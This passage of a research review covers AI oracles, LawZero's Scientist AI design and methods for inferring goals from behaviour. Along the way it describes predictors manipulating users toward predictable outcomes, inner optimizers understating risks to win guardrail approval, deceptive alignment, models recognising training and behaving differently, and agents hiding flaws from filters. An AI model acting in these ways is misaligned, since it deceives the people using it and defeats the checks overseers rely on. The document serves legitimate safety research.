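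The oracle also learns only when an answer is erased. If one answer in a hundred is erased, it takes about a hundred questions to get one graded answer. Each question must have an outcome that the automatic process can measure, so asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone will test the treatment even when the answer is erased. Users also can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. The 2021 paper's version avoids real erasures by simulating them in the model the system uses for planning, but it then depends entirely on that model.

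Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the system to a short list of answers that people have judged safe. This makes it hard for the system to send a persuasive message, but answering "yes" when asked whether a bank will fail is enough to start a run. They therefore advise against asking such an oracle about any possibility that could become likely just by being named.

### Reporting a set of values

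In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects that counterfactual questions are about the wrong world. A founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed wants to know what will happen after she and her investors read the answer. In Heitzig's example, announcing a 10%, 80% or 90% chance would make that the actual chance. If the oracle picks one of these, it makes a decision about her company that she never asked it to make. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) would leave such choices to separate software with explicit, audited rules. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, determined entirely by a rule fixed in advance.

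The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result from people acting on it, including people who take only part of it seriously. If *f(C)* is the probability of the event after the oracle reports the set *C*, the condition is

*C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }*

where *C′* stands for any part of *C*, including the empty set, which means giving no answer. Heitzig proves that a smallest such set always exists. To look for it, one starts with the result of giving no answer, adds the result of announcing every part of the set so far, and repeats until nothing new appears. (Some cases need infinitely many steps, so Heitzig also gives a version with rounded answers that always finishes.)

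Suppose depositors at the original bank would stay calm if the oracle said nothing. The first step then gives 5%, and announcing 5% also leads to 5%, so the oracle reports that number. If silence would instead cause a run, the same rule gives 99%. The system has no choice to make, but its answer depends heavily on what people would do without an answer.

The startup example has the same weakness. If the system gives no answer, the founder's chance is 40%. The smallest set consists mostly of values between 10% and about 26%, plus a few scattered points up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90%, although announcing either would make it true. Heitzig offers a variant that must include every self-fulfilling value, which produces the whole range from 10% to 90%. This treats the possible futures more evenly, but the founder learns very little from it.

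Both versions also need good estimates of how people would react to answers they never receive. Only the answer the oracle gives can be compared with an outcome, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate reactions to the others. The proofs show that the rule removes the choice between self-fulfilling answers, but not that a trained system's estimates of people's reactions would be free of the same bias towards predictable outcomes.

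### Is an oracle already an agent?

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes an oracle in a persistent world as an agent whose actions are pieces of text. The oracle has less control than a robot or a program with access to files, but its answers still change the world that later questions are about. Even if its only goal is to keep its future prediction errors small, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable and to manipulate users into asking easier questions.

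Genewein and colleagues are right that a system that produces only text can still do harm, as the example of the bank's depositors shows. But an agent, as this report uses the term, also chooses its actions to pursue a goal, and the incentive they describe comes from a goal they assume the system has. The lender's model affects applicants, but it does not choose its outputs in order to affect them. Genewein and colleagues also say that high capability without agency is possible in theory, though they expect economic pressure to favour autonomous systems.

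Their argument is strongest for a system whose score covers a long series of questions. Bostrom's precaution of resetting an oracle after each question removes the incentive to influence later questions, although the oracle can still gain from a self-fulfilling answer to the current one. Krueger and colleagues' experiment shows that developers can unintentionally reintroduce the longer-term incentive by keeping the versions that score best over many rounds.

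## Can a capable predictor be trained to have no goals?

The Scientist AI programme is the most developed attempt to stop training from favouring predictors that, like the bank's forecaster, gain from influencing what they predict. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the Université de Montréal, leads the programme and launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build it. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025), LawZero had 15 staff and $30 million, enough to operate for about 18 months.

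Earlier work on oracles was mostly about how to contain a superintelligent system that already existed and might have goals. Bengio's team wants to train one that never develops goals. Their training rule removes an important source of goals, but it is much harder to show that no others remain, and nobody has yet trained such a system at scale.

### Theories and answers

Bengio and twelve co-authors published the first full plan in 2025. According to LawZero's summary, they are concerned that AI agents able to pursue goals across almost all human tasks pose dangers ranging from misuse to an irreversible loss of control. A language model first learns to imitate text by people, who have goals and want to stay alive. Developers then reward it for answers that people like. Either step could give the model goals that nobody specified. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues,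 describes three pillars of agency: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the means a system has for acting on the world. LawZero wants to increase intelligence and restrict the other two.

Dung and Mai (2025) explain in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that the 2025 design has two parts. A world model forms theories to explain the observed data, and an inference engine uses them to answer questions. Suppose a server has crashed three times in a week. The world model might give a probability of 60% to a memory fault, 30% to a bug in a recent update and 10% to an attack. If the chance of another crash tomorrow is 90% with a memory fault, 50% with a bug and 20% with an attack, the engine answers 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 71%. It averages over the theories instead of committing to one, and takes no action on the server.

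### What the Predictor estimates

The central component of Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design, the Predictor, takes a statement *y* and a context *x* and returns *Q(y|x)*, its estimate of the probability that *y* is true given *x*. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the estimate is 0.05. A language model instead calculates how likely different words are to come next.

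Training pushes *Q* towards this target:

*Pₙ(y|x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)*

Here *P₀* is the prior, a set of probabilities fixed before the system sees any data. It might favour simpler causal explanations. *Dₙ* is a dataset of *n* observations, and *Pₙ* is the posterior, the result of updating the prior on those observations. Calculating the posterior exactly is usually infeasible, so the Predictor approximates it. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if it reports its approximation regardless of the answer's effects. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, for example because it has too little data.

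A second network, the Explainer, helps with hard questions. It generates statements that might be relevant to the answer, the Predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true, and the system averages the results over several sets of statements. Users can read these statements as well as the final number.

### Marking claims by source

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, illustrate the design with an AI agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor would estimate how likely the patch is to fix the vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or create a new security weakness. Suppose the computers belong to a hospital and the company supplying the patch says it is safe.

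Before any text reaches the Predictor, a step called contextualization marks who said what. It records the company's assurance that the patch is safe as a communication act, meaning that the company said so on a particular date. The Predictor has to estimate separately whether the patch is safe. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements enter the data as facts.

The distinction matters because companies say their products are safe whether or not they are. Suppose the patch has a 70% chance of being safe before anyone comments on it, and suppliers vouch for 99% of safe patches and 90% of unsafe ones. The supplier's statement raises the probability only to 72%. If the patch also passes a test that 95% of safe patches and 10% of unsafe ones pass, the probability rises to 96%.

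Contextualization is also meant to stop the Predictor from copying human goals. A language model trained to continue stories about characters who fear death learns to write as they do. The Predictor instead learns that an author wrote those words, and has to explain why. For every claim in the data, the Explainer must include the claim being true as one possible explanation, so that training involves more than predicting what people say.

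Bengio and colleagues list what contextualization must achieve but do not give a complete algorithm for it. They also assume that a Predictor trained mostly on records of who said what will learn what it means for a claim to be true. If it doesn't, someone who asks whether the patch is safe might get the probability that an expert would call it safe.

### Training without feedback from deployed answers

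Consequence-invariant training means nothing in the training process may reward, penalise or select a Predictor for the effects its answers have once people use them. Developers fix the dataset before training starts. The Predictor can learn to forecast what would happen after someone reads its answer, but developers may not feed the actual result back into the same training run or use it to choose between versions. They may add it to the data for a later run as an ordinary observation.

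Under this rule, a developer in the bank example may not compare two forecasters on the accuracy of predictions that depositors heard, so a forecaster gains nothing from causing a run. The rule would also forbid the population-based training in Krueger and colleagues' experiment, which copied programs whose predictions had made the world easier to predict.

Bengio and colleagues argue that consequence-invariant training should stop preferences from forming. Their reason is that reliably bringing about an unlikely outcome takes a search, and a search needs a signal of whether it is getting closer. Developers who reward an agent for results supply this signal. In consequence-invariant training, the only signal is how well the Predictor fits the posterior.

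They make the idea precise with symmetries, which are relabellings of the possible futures that leave the past alone and swap only futures the prior treats as equally likely. Training is consequence-invariant if no such relabelling changes how it updates a Predictor. In one of their examples, a marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. If a predictor announces a probability between 25% and 75% for a step to the right, that becomes the actual probability. The predictor could therefore steer the marker towards +10 by announcing 75% whenever the marker is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above, and every forecast would be accurate.

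But left and right are interchangeable in this example. A predictor that respects this symmetry and announces 75% at +5 must announce 25% at −5, so it cannot pull the marker towards +10 from both places. It could still steer the marker towards 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 in place. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior has this symmetry, but they require only the training process to have it, because an imperfect Predictor can make mistakes that favour one side.

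The rule may be hard to maintain beyond a single training run. Even if no developer selects Predictors for the effects of their deployed answers, banks do so if they buy whichever Predictor had the best record last year.

### Checking the patch

The scaffold around the Predictor uses it as a guardrail. Bengio and colleagues define the guardrail for releasing answers, and Lu and Bengio apply the same idea to an agent's actions. In a simplified form, the scaffold asks for the probability of a listed harm *H* with and without the action, and calculates

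*Δ = logit Q(H | action) − logit Q(H | no action)*

where *logit p = ln(p/(1 − p))* is the natural logarithm of the odds. If *Δ* reaches a chosen threshold, the scaffold blocks the action.

Let *H* be a failure of the hospital's records system within a week. Its probability is 1% without the patch and 3% with it. The patch therefore raises the odds from 1:99 to 3:97, or about threefold, so *Δ* is 1.12. A threshold of 0.69, which corresponds to a doubling of the odds, would block the patch. The agent might then propose trying the patch on one computer first. If this lowers the probability of a failure to 1.2%, *Δ* is 0.18 and the trial can go ahead.

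However, leaving the software unpatched may let attackers in. If *H* includes failures caused by attacks, its probability might be 5% without the patch and 3% with it, and the patch would pass the same rule immediately. The result depends on which harms the designers include in *H*. Bengio and colleagues define their rule for cases where doing nothing is the cautious choice, and say other cases need separate analysis.

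Unlike a counterfactual oracle, the Predictor can also forecast what would happen if people read its answer. If several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, the scaffold's rule might be to choose the one with the lowest predicted harm, which would be the 5% forecast in the bank example.

### What the safety theorem proves

Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a set amount, compared with withholding every answer. Their theorem states that at every step of training

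*probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R*

If Predictors are sorted into bands with similar training error, *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band under the random settings from which training starts. *C* is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

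The proof takes only a few lines, but showing that *C* and *R* are small is harder. For *R*, Bengio and colleagues consider a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 users over 100 critical messages each, the Predictor would have to misjudge 10,000 messages as safe. If the mistakes were independent and each had a probability of 1%, the probability of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

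This number is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But a neural network's mistakes often have a common cause. A Predictor that had learned to treat flattery as harmless could misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason, so *R* might be far larger than the example suggests.

Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to be small because training contains no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors. This is a good reason not to expect training to systematically favour them, but it doesn't give *C* a value. They acknowledge that nobody can directly compute *C* or *R* in practice. Testers could refute the claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar training error, but finding none would be much weaker evidence that the claim is true.

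The full safety argument also assumes that nobody has tampered with the prior or the data, and that a perfect Predictor would be safe behind the guardrail. The second assumption can fail when small risks compound. If each of 100 approved patches multiplied the odds of a serious failure by 1.05, the odds would rise about 130-fold. The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, agents that someone builds around a Predictor, or errors caused by a lack of data.

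### What LawZero has built

LawZero's list of research in late November 2026 included no trained Scientist AI, and Bengio and colleagues leave empirical tests of the design to future work. They cite an early implementation by Deleu and colleagues from 2022, but it learns how variables in a network depend on one another, a much narrower task than judging statements in ordinary language. In July 2026, NVIDIA donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale (LawZero, 2026).

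LawZero's researchers ran a related experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. While a model processed a text, they disturbed its internal activity at one sentence, either by blanking out part of the activity or by adding random noise. The models could identify the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples in the prompt to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart. Some developers blank out part of a model's activity during training, so a model might be able to recognise when it is in training and behave differently afterwards. The experiment did not test Scientist AI, which is meant to solve this problem.

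Bengio and colleagues suggest gathering evidence by training an existing language model further on contextualized data. This would be a cheaper first test, although the final Predictor would not start from a language model. They argue that their design could in principle predict as well as language models do. Dung and Mai expect it to be substantially less capable for the foreseeable future, which would add to the pressure on companies to build ordinary agents instead.

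### Could goals form without a reward?

Dung and Mai suggest that agency might emerge naturally, perhaps almost inevitably, in sufficiently capable systems. It could arise through an inner optimizer, a procedure that forms inside a network during training and searches for ways to reach some outcome. For example, a network may need to search for good chess moves to predict a player's moves. This search is harmless if it is only used to forecast the game, but a similar procedure might come to select the Predictor's own answers.

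Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can forecast a schemer's behaviour without scheming. If an inner optimizer understated a patch's risk to get the patch approved, its estimate would depart from the posterior, which would raise its training error. Some of its reasoning should also show up in the Explainer's statements, because the probabilities of those statements affect the final answer.

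How much the training error rises depends on what share of training questions concern harm. If only one training query in a million concerned the safety of patches, a Predictor could get every one of those queries badly wrong with almost no effect on its average error. The design therefore requires questions about harm to have a non-negligible weight in training, though training can't include every question that will matter later. The Explainer is also an incomplete check because, as Bengio and colleagues concede, a network might contain beliefs that it never expresses in words.

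Dung and Mai list seven general ways safety methods could fail, and find that Scientist AI avoids four of them. One is deceptive alignment, in which a system pretends to share its developers' goals. They reason that such deception requires agency, so this argument applies only if training has produced a Predictor without agency.

A Predictor without goals could also help people pursue harmful goals. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% probability that they would, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds it. Such refusals can also keep useful answers from people who ask similar questions with good intentions.

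*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a game in which an attacker and a defender each search one of two places for treasure. If both choose the same place, each gets half of the value on average. When both guess, each expects a half. Telling only the defender where the treasure is raises her expected share to three quarters, but telling both leaves it at a half. An AI can't give the defender this advantage unless it can tell who is asking.

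### A guard as capable as the agent

An agent that writes a patch may be able to hide a flaw in it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) ask why anyone with such a guardrail would use the untrusted agent at all. They also prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that efficient external filters cannot reliably separate harmful from harmless inputs or outputs for every AI system.

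A partial answer is that the guardrail and the agent do different jobs. The Predictor can estimate whether a patch will work, but something else has to write the patch. Companies also already use agents, and a guardrail could make them safer even if starting over would be better. The proof shows that some systems defeat such filters, but not how many real agents do.

A guardrail could block any patch whose effects it can't predict well. But a well-hidden flaw would look like ordinary code, so a guardrail strict enough to catch it would probably block many good patches too. This is a serious limit on using the Predictor as a guardrail for a more capable agent.

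Ball and colleagues also question why a trustworthy Scientist AI would need a second one to check its output. One possible reason, as in the toxin example, is that even an accurate answer can be harmful.

### Building an agent from the Predictor

In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio agreed that the design is more compatible with agency than people had realized, and said he could have communicated this better. Tallinn's "master" program would turn the Predictor into part of an agent by querying it for the probability that each possible action would achieve a user's goal. Bengio and colleagues also expect that a good enough Predictor could reproduce a language model's next-word predictions. Someone could therefore ask it what a capable agent would do next, and then do that.

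An advantage of building agents this way is that the goal and the safety rules are in code that people can read, instead of in a network's weights. The Predictor also estimates the harm of each action before the agent takes it. But Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of such agents to future work.

Searching through many plans makes the Predictor's mistakes more dangerous. A guardrail that wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand will nearly always stop an agent that proposes only one, but a scaffold that tries 10,000 harmful plans will find about ten that pass. It could also find plans that cause harms nobody thought to list. Bengio and colleagues' theorem about the Predictor does not require a perfect definition of harm. They add that a definition able to withstand this kind of search would arguably already solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems do what people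 intend.

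## Can behaviour show that a system pursues a goal?

If training did give a Predictor goals, as Dung and Mai fear, nobody could read them directly from its weights. Researchers mostly have to infer a system's goals from its behaviour. Behaviour can show that a goal predicts a system's choices much better than a rival explanation does, especially if experimenters change the consequences of those choices. But it can't distinguish between goals that predict the same choices.

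### Agents and devices

The usual starting point is Dennett's distinction between ways of predicting things. Someone who takes the physical stance towards an object predicts its motion from the laws of physics and what the object is made of. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent and predicts that it will do what it believes will satisfy its desires. The physical stance is enough for a falling stone, but the intentional stance works better for AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. One of AlphaGo's networks can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network is a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

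Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that gives its output for each input, and an agent by the function it optimises. Bayes' rule then says how far the observed behaviour should shift an observer's odds:

*odds after = odds before × P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device)*

Suppose a system moves around a grid and can go up, down, left or right. If it is heading for a red balloon, each move towards the balloon has a probability of 0.9. If it moves at random, every move has a probability of 0.25. Each move towards the balloon therefore multiplies the odds that the system has this goal by 0.9/0.25 = 3.6. After eight such moves the likelihood ratio is 3.6⁸, or about 28,000. An observer who started with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the goal should now put them at about 28 to 1 in favour.

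A single mistake greatly weakens the evidence. If the remaining 0.1 is split evenly among the three other moves, one wrong move out of eight cuts the ratio to about 1,000, and the same observer ends up at roughly even odds.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that they moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In their model, an agent heads for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes, while a device reacts only to its last move and whatever is directly in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the method favoured the device description by more than 200 million to 1. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the method favoured the agent description by about 940 to 1. It also favoured the agent description when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, because the blue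 balloon is hard to reach by accident.

In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, turned back before reaching it and went to the green one. The device description fits these moves better if the observer considers only agents with a single fixed goal, but the agent description fits much better if the observer also considers agents that occasionally change goals. The verdict therefore depends partly on which kinds of agent the observer considers.

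### A lookup table that makes the same moves

Random movement is easy to rule out as an explanation, but a lookup table is much harder to rule out. A table with eight entries, one for each move the system made, gives the whole sequence a probability of 1, while the balloon hypothesis gives it only 0.9⁸, or 43%, so the table is the better explanation if fit is the only criterion.

The table loses because its description is longer. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving a device whose description takes *ℓ* bits a prior weight of 2^−*ℓ*. Naming one of four moves takes 2 bits, so the table's eight entries take 16 bits and its weight is 1 in 65,536. Naming one of four balloons also takes 2 bits, so the balloon hypothesis has a weight of ¼. Multiplying each weight by the fit puts the balloon hypothesis ahead by about 7,000 to 1. The penalty is reasonable, since there are 65,536 such tables and an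 observer could pick out the right one only after seeing the moves.

Still, everything the system did is consistent with the table. A bigger table, with an entry for every situation the system could meet, would also match its behaviour in all future tests, so only the length of the descriptions could decide between the two explanations. That length depends on what the observer counts. The calculation above leaves out the planner, the program that works out which moves lead to a balloon. If describing a planner took 1,000 bits, the table would be the better explanation until the system had made more than 500 moves. A device can also contain a planner, so Orseau and colleagues note that describing an agent as a device never takes more than a fixed number of extra bits.

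A thermostat is a borderline case because describing it as a device ("heat when the room is below the set temperature") takes about as many words as describing it as an agent ("keep the room near the set temperature").

### Changing what the actions do

If a rock happens to be just the right size to block a pipe, an observer who looks only at its behaviour might conclude that its goal is to stop the water. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to Orseau and colleagues' method in *Discovering Agents*. They add that the method struggles when a system has only one simple choice, because the choice can already be described so briefly that citing a goal wouldn't make the description shorter.

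They instead ask whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size and let the water through. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chooses and a 0.25 probability of slipping to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. The experimenters then move the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, and give the mouse enough trials to notice. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that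 wants cheese starts choosing left. It should also switch if they instead keep the cheese mostly on the right and make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

The same approach can distinguish a goal from a means to it. If the experimenters hand out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up, a mouse that cared about its position only as a way to get cheese no longer has a reason to adjust to the ice.

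A thermostat fails this test, as it failed Miehling and colleagues' similar one. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most reinforcement learning systems, which learn from rewards, the same way, because a system's policy is frozen after training and only retraining would adapt it. A language model is a less clear case because, although its weights are frozen too, it may well adapt on the spot if its prompt says that the commands for up and down have been swapped.

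The test also helps with the forecaster that announces a bank's failure. Suppose the bank becomes so safe that the calm forecast now has the lower error. A forecaster that steers towards predictable outcomes should switch to the calm forecast after learning of the change. One that had only settled on 99% need not change, because 99% is still accurate. If the switch happens only after developers compare a new batch of forecasters, the steering comes from their selection process rather than from any single forecaster.

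Kenton and colleagues' procedure requires someone to decide which variables to include. If a model of the mouse includes its position but leaves out the cheese, the procedure will label the position as the goal. Their proof that the procedure finds the right agents also assumes that every agent responds optimally to each change, which no real mouse or language model does. Tom Everitt, a co-author, commented under zac_kenton's Alignment Forum post about the work that its main value is conceptual clarification, and that practical algorithms are almost irrelevant.

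### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They begin with a utility function that the system might be pursuing. For every level of success that is possible, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that each of these model policies assumes nothing about the system except how well it does. They then find the model policy that best predicts the system's real choices and compare it with random guessing:

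*MEG = max E[ Σ ( ln q(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]*

Here *d* is a choice, *s* is what the system observes before making it, *n* is the number of options and *q* is a model policy. The sum covers all the system's decisions, *E* is the average over what the system actually does, and the maximum is over the model policies. Each term is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, like the 3.6 in the balloon example. MEG is therefore the average evidence that the system's behaviour gives for the goal over pure chance.

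In the smallest case, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and walks towards it 80% of the time. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. For a single decision like this, the model policies choose an option of utility *u* with probability proportional to *e*^(*βu*), where *β* measures how reliably the mouse picks the better option. At *β* = ln 2 the two options have weights of 2 and ½, so the model mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 2/2.5 = 0.8, which is the best match. The score is then

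0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, though MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could add a minus sign to its score.

Success at an easy task is weak evidence of a goal, so it gets a lower score. MacDermott and colleagues computed perfect policies for a grid with a cliff along one edge. Measured against the true goal, the policy scored 37.8 with one goal square and 18.9 with four, because with four squares many other policies would also have done well. When an algorithm instead searched for the utility function that best fitted the policy, the score with four squares stayed at about 35. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked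 strongly directed at a narrower goal than the real one.

MEG also does not reliably distinguish goals from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, it scores at least as high for the step as for the outcome. For example, a mouse that can get cheese only by reaching a certain square will score at least as high for reaching the square as for getting the cheese. Its behaviour in a single environment therefore can't show whether it wants the square for its own sake. An experimenter has to break the link between the square and the cheese to find out.

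The score also depends on which variables the utility function can refer to. If these include the system's own actions, every system that behaves predictably gets the top score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs. A low score may only mean that nobody tested the right goal.

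### Lack of ability or lack of effort

A system can fail at a task because it isn't pursuing the goal or because it isn't good enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by measuring how much of its ability a model uses:

*GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result)*

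One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model can measure each block any number of times, but every measurement has a random error of about 10%. The researchers first test how accurately the model estimates a block's height as a separate task, then use the result to calculate how tall its towers should be. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's measuring skill should allow 18 cm, and it builds towers of 17 cm, its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring skill allows.

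Most of the eight models tested in March and April 2025 scored below 1 on some tasks, often because they took too few measurements before building. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. Current models are much stronger, so these scores don't show how they would do. Distinguishing ability from goal pursuit is still useful, because an observer who ignores ability would mistake a weak agent for one without a goal.

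### A language model in a maze

A model may also choose badly because it has the wrong picture of its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined how GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model whose weights are public, represents its surroundings internally. At each step the model received a complete text map of a grid, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and the goal, and chose one of four moves. The 300 grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like, and the model attempted each one ten times.

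The model did worse on harder grids. All of its moves were optimal on open grids, compared with 66.6% in the mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is good evidence that the model was responding to the layout of the task rather than, say, favouring moves to the right.

Arghal and colleagues then added keys to the grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, so that the key was useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key about two thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data that keys mean progress in games. But the prompt included long instructions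 for picking up keys and opening doors, which may have been enough to draw the model to the key.

To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained small networks, called probes, to predict what was in each square from the model's internal activity just before it started to reason. The best probes were right for about 70% of squares. They located the model's position and the goal to within two steps on average, even on the largest grids, but were poor at finding walls. On the 11 × 11 grids, a probe that could only add up weighted signals reached 39% accuracy, compared with 76% for a more flexible one, so the model does not seem to store the map in a simple form.

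Another decoder predicted the next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 66% of the time (against 25% for guessing) using activity recorded after the model had reasoned. It got the first five moves all right 7.3% of the time (against 0.1% for guessing) using activity recorded before reasoning. The model therefore had at least a rough plan before it began to reason in words.

The decoded maps let Arghal and colleagues check whether a wrong move might have been sensible given what the model "believed":

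| Grid size | Moves that were optimal on the true map | Moves that were optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 58% of the wrong moves made sense on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but some of the matches would occur by chance, since there are only four moves. The true map also predicted the model's moves at least as well as the decoded one at every grid size, which is odd if the model acted on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues reply that the model represents positions with uncertainty, which is lost when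 only the single best guess is kept. When they allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true map did. However, allowing more positions also allows more moves to count as correct.

The causal evidence is weaker still. The researchers copied in internal activity from a run where the goal or the model was in a different place, to see whether the model would change its move. Copying a single layer's activity never worked in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers together always worked, but doing this at the part of the prompt that contains the map is close to showing the model a different map. So probes can extract information about the goal from the model's internal activity, but nobody has yet shown that the model uses it in that form.

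### Is there a fact about what the goal is?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no method of this kind can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, a hungry mouse searches a maze that has no cheese in it. Nothing the mouse does can affect whether it gets cheese, so its MEG for cheese is 0, the same as for a mouse that wanders aimlessly. In another, a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns, so its behaviour can't show whether it wanted to be swallowed. These examples are a problem for reading MEG as a measure of desire, but less so if it measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues intend, because researchers can put the hungry mouse in a maze that does have cheese.

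Their objection about the wording of goals is harder to answer. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might or might not settle for cheese tomorrow. Each such condition doubles the number of possible goals, so ten conditions give 1,024. An experimenter can test one condition at a time, for example by offering white cheese next to something yellow that isn't cheese. But experiments can't distinguish between goals that differ only in situations nobody has tried.

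Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that measuring one agent at a time will work outside toy examples. If two mice compete for the same cheese and one walks away, the other can't tell whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To work out what either mouse wants, an observer has to model what each expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. They recommend observing agents in realistic simulations with many participants instead. That seems sensible, though someone still has to decide which behaviour would be worrying.

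Looking inside a language model doesn't settle whether it pursues a goal either. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) fine-tuned language models on mathematics problems and trained a classifier on their internal activity. Some models learned from every token and others from a single random token. Xu and Rivera treated the second group as more goal-directed, by analogy with an agent that gets rewards only rarely and has to plan ahead for them. The classifier could also tell the groups apart on a second set of problems. The two kinds of training therefore leave different traces, but those traces are evidence about goals only if the analogy holds.

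Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then tested whether classifiers could tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal has no unique signature because networks can implement it in many ways. This is weak evidence about language models, because the small networks sorted data points and did not act on anything. The classifiers were also given only raw weights, whereas Arghal and colleagues recorded a model's activity during a task and found the location of its goal in that activity.

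The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They are right that an observer has to supply the possible goals and the rival explanations, and can't get them from behaviour alone, however much of it there is. But some attributions are still better than others. Once Arghal and colleagues had chosen "reach the goal square" and a rival such as "move at random", which of the two better predicted the model's moves was a matter of fact, and the result was the same when they rotated the grids. They can't claim that reaching the square was the model's own goal in any deeper sense, because they had told it to go there in the prompt.

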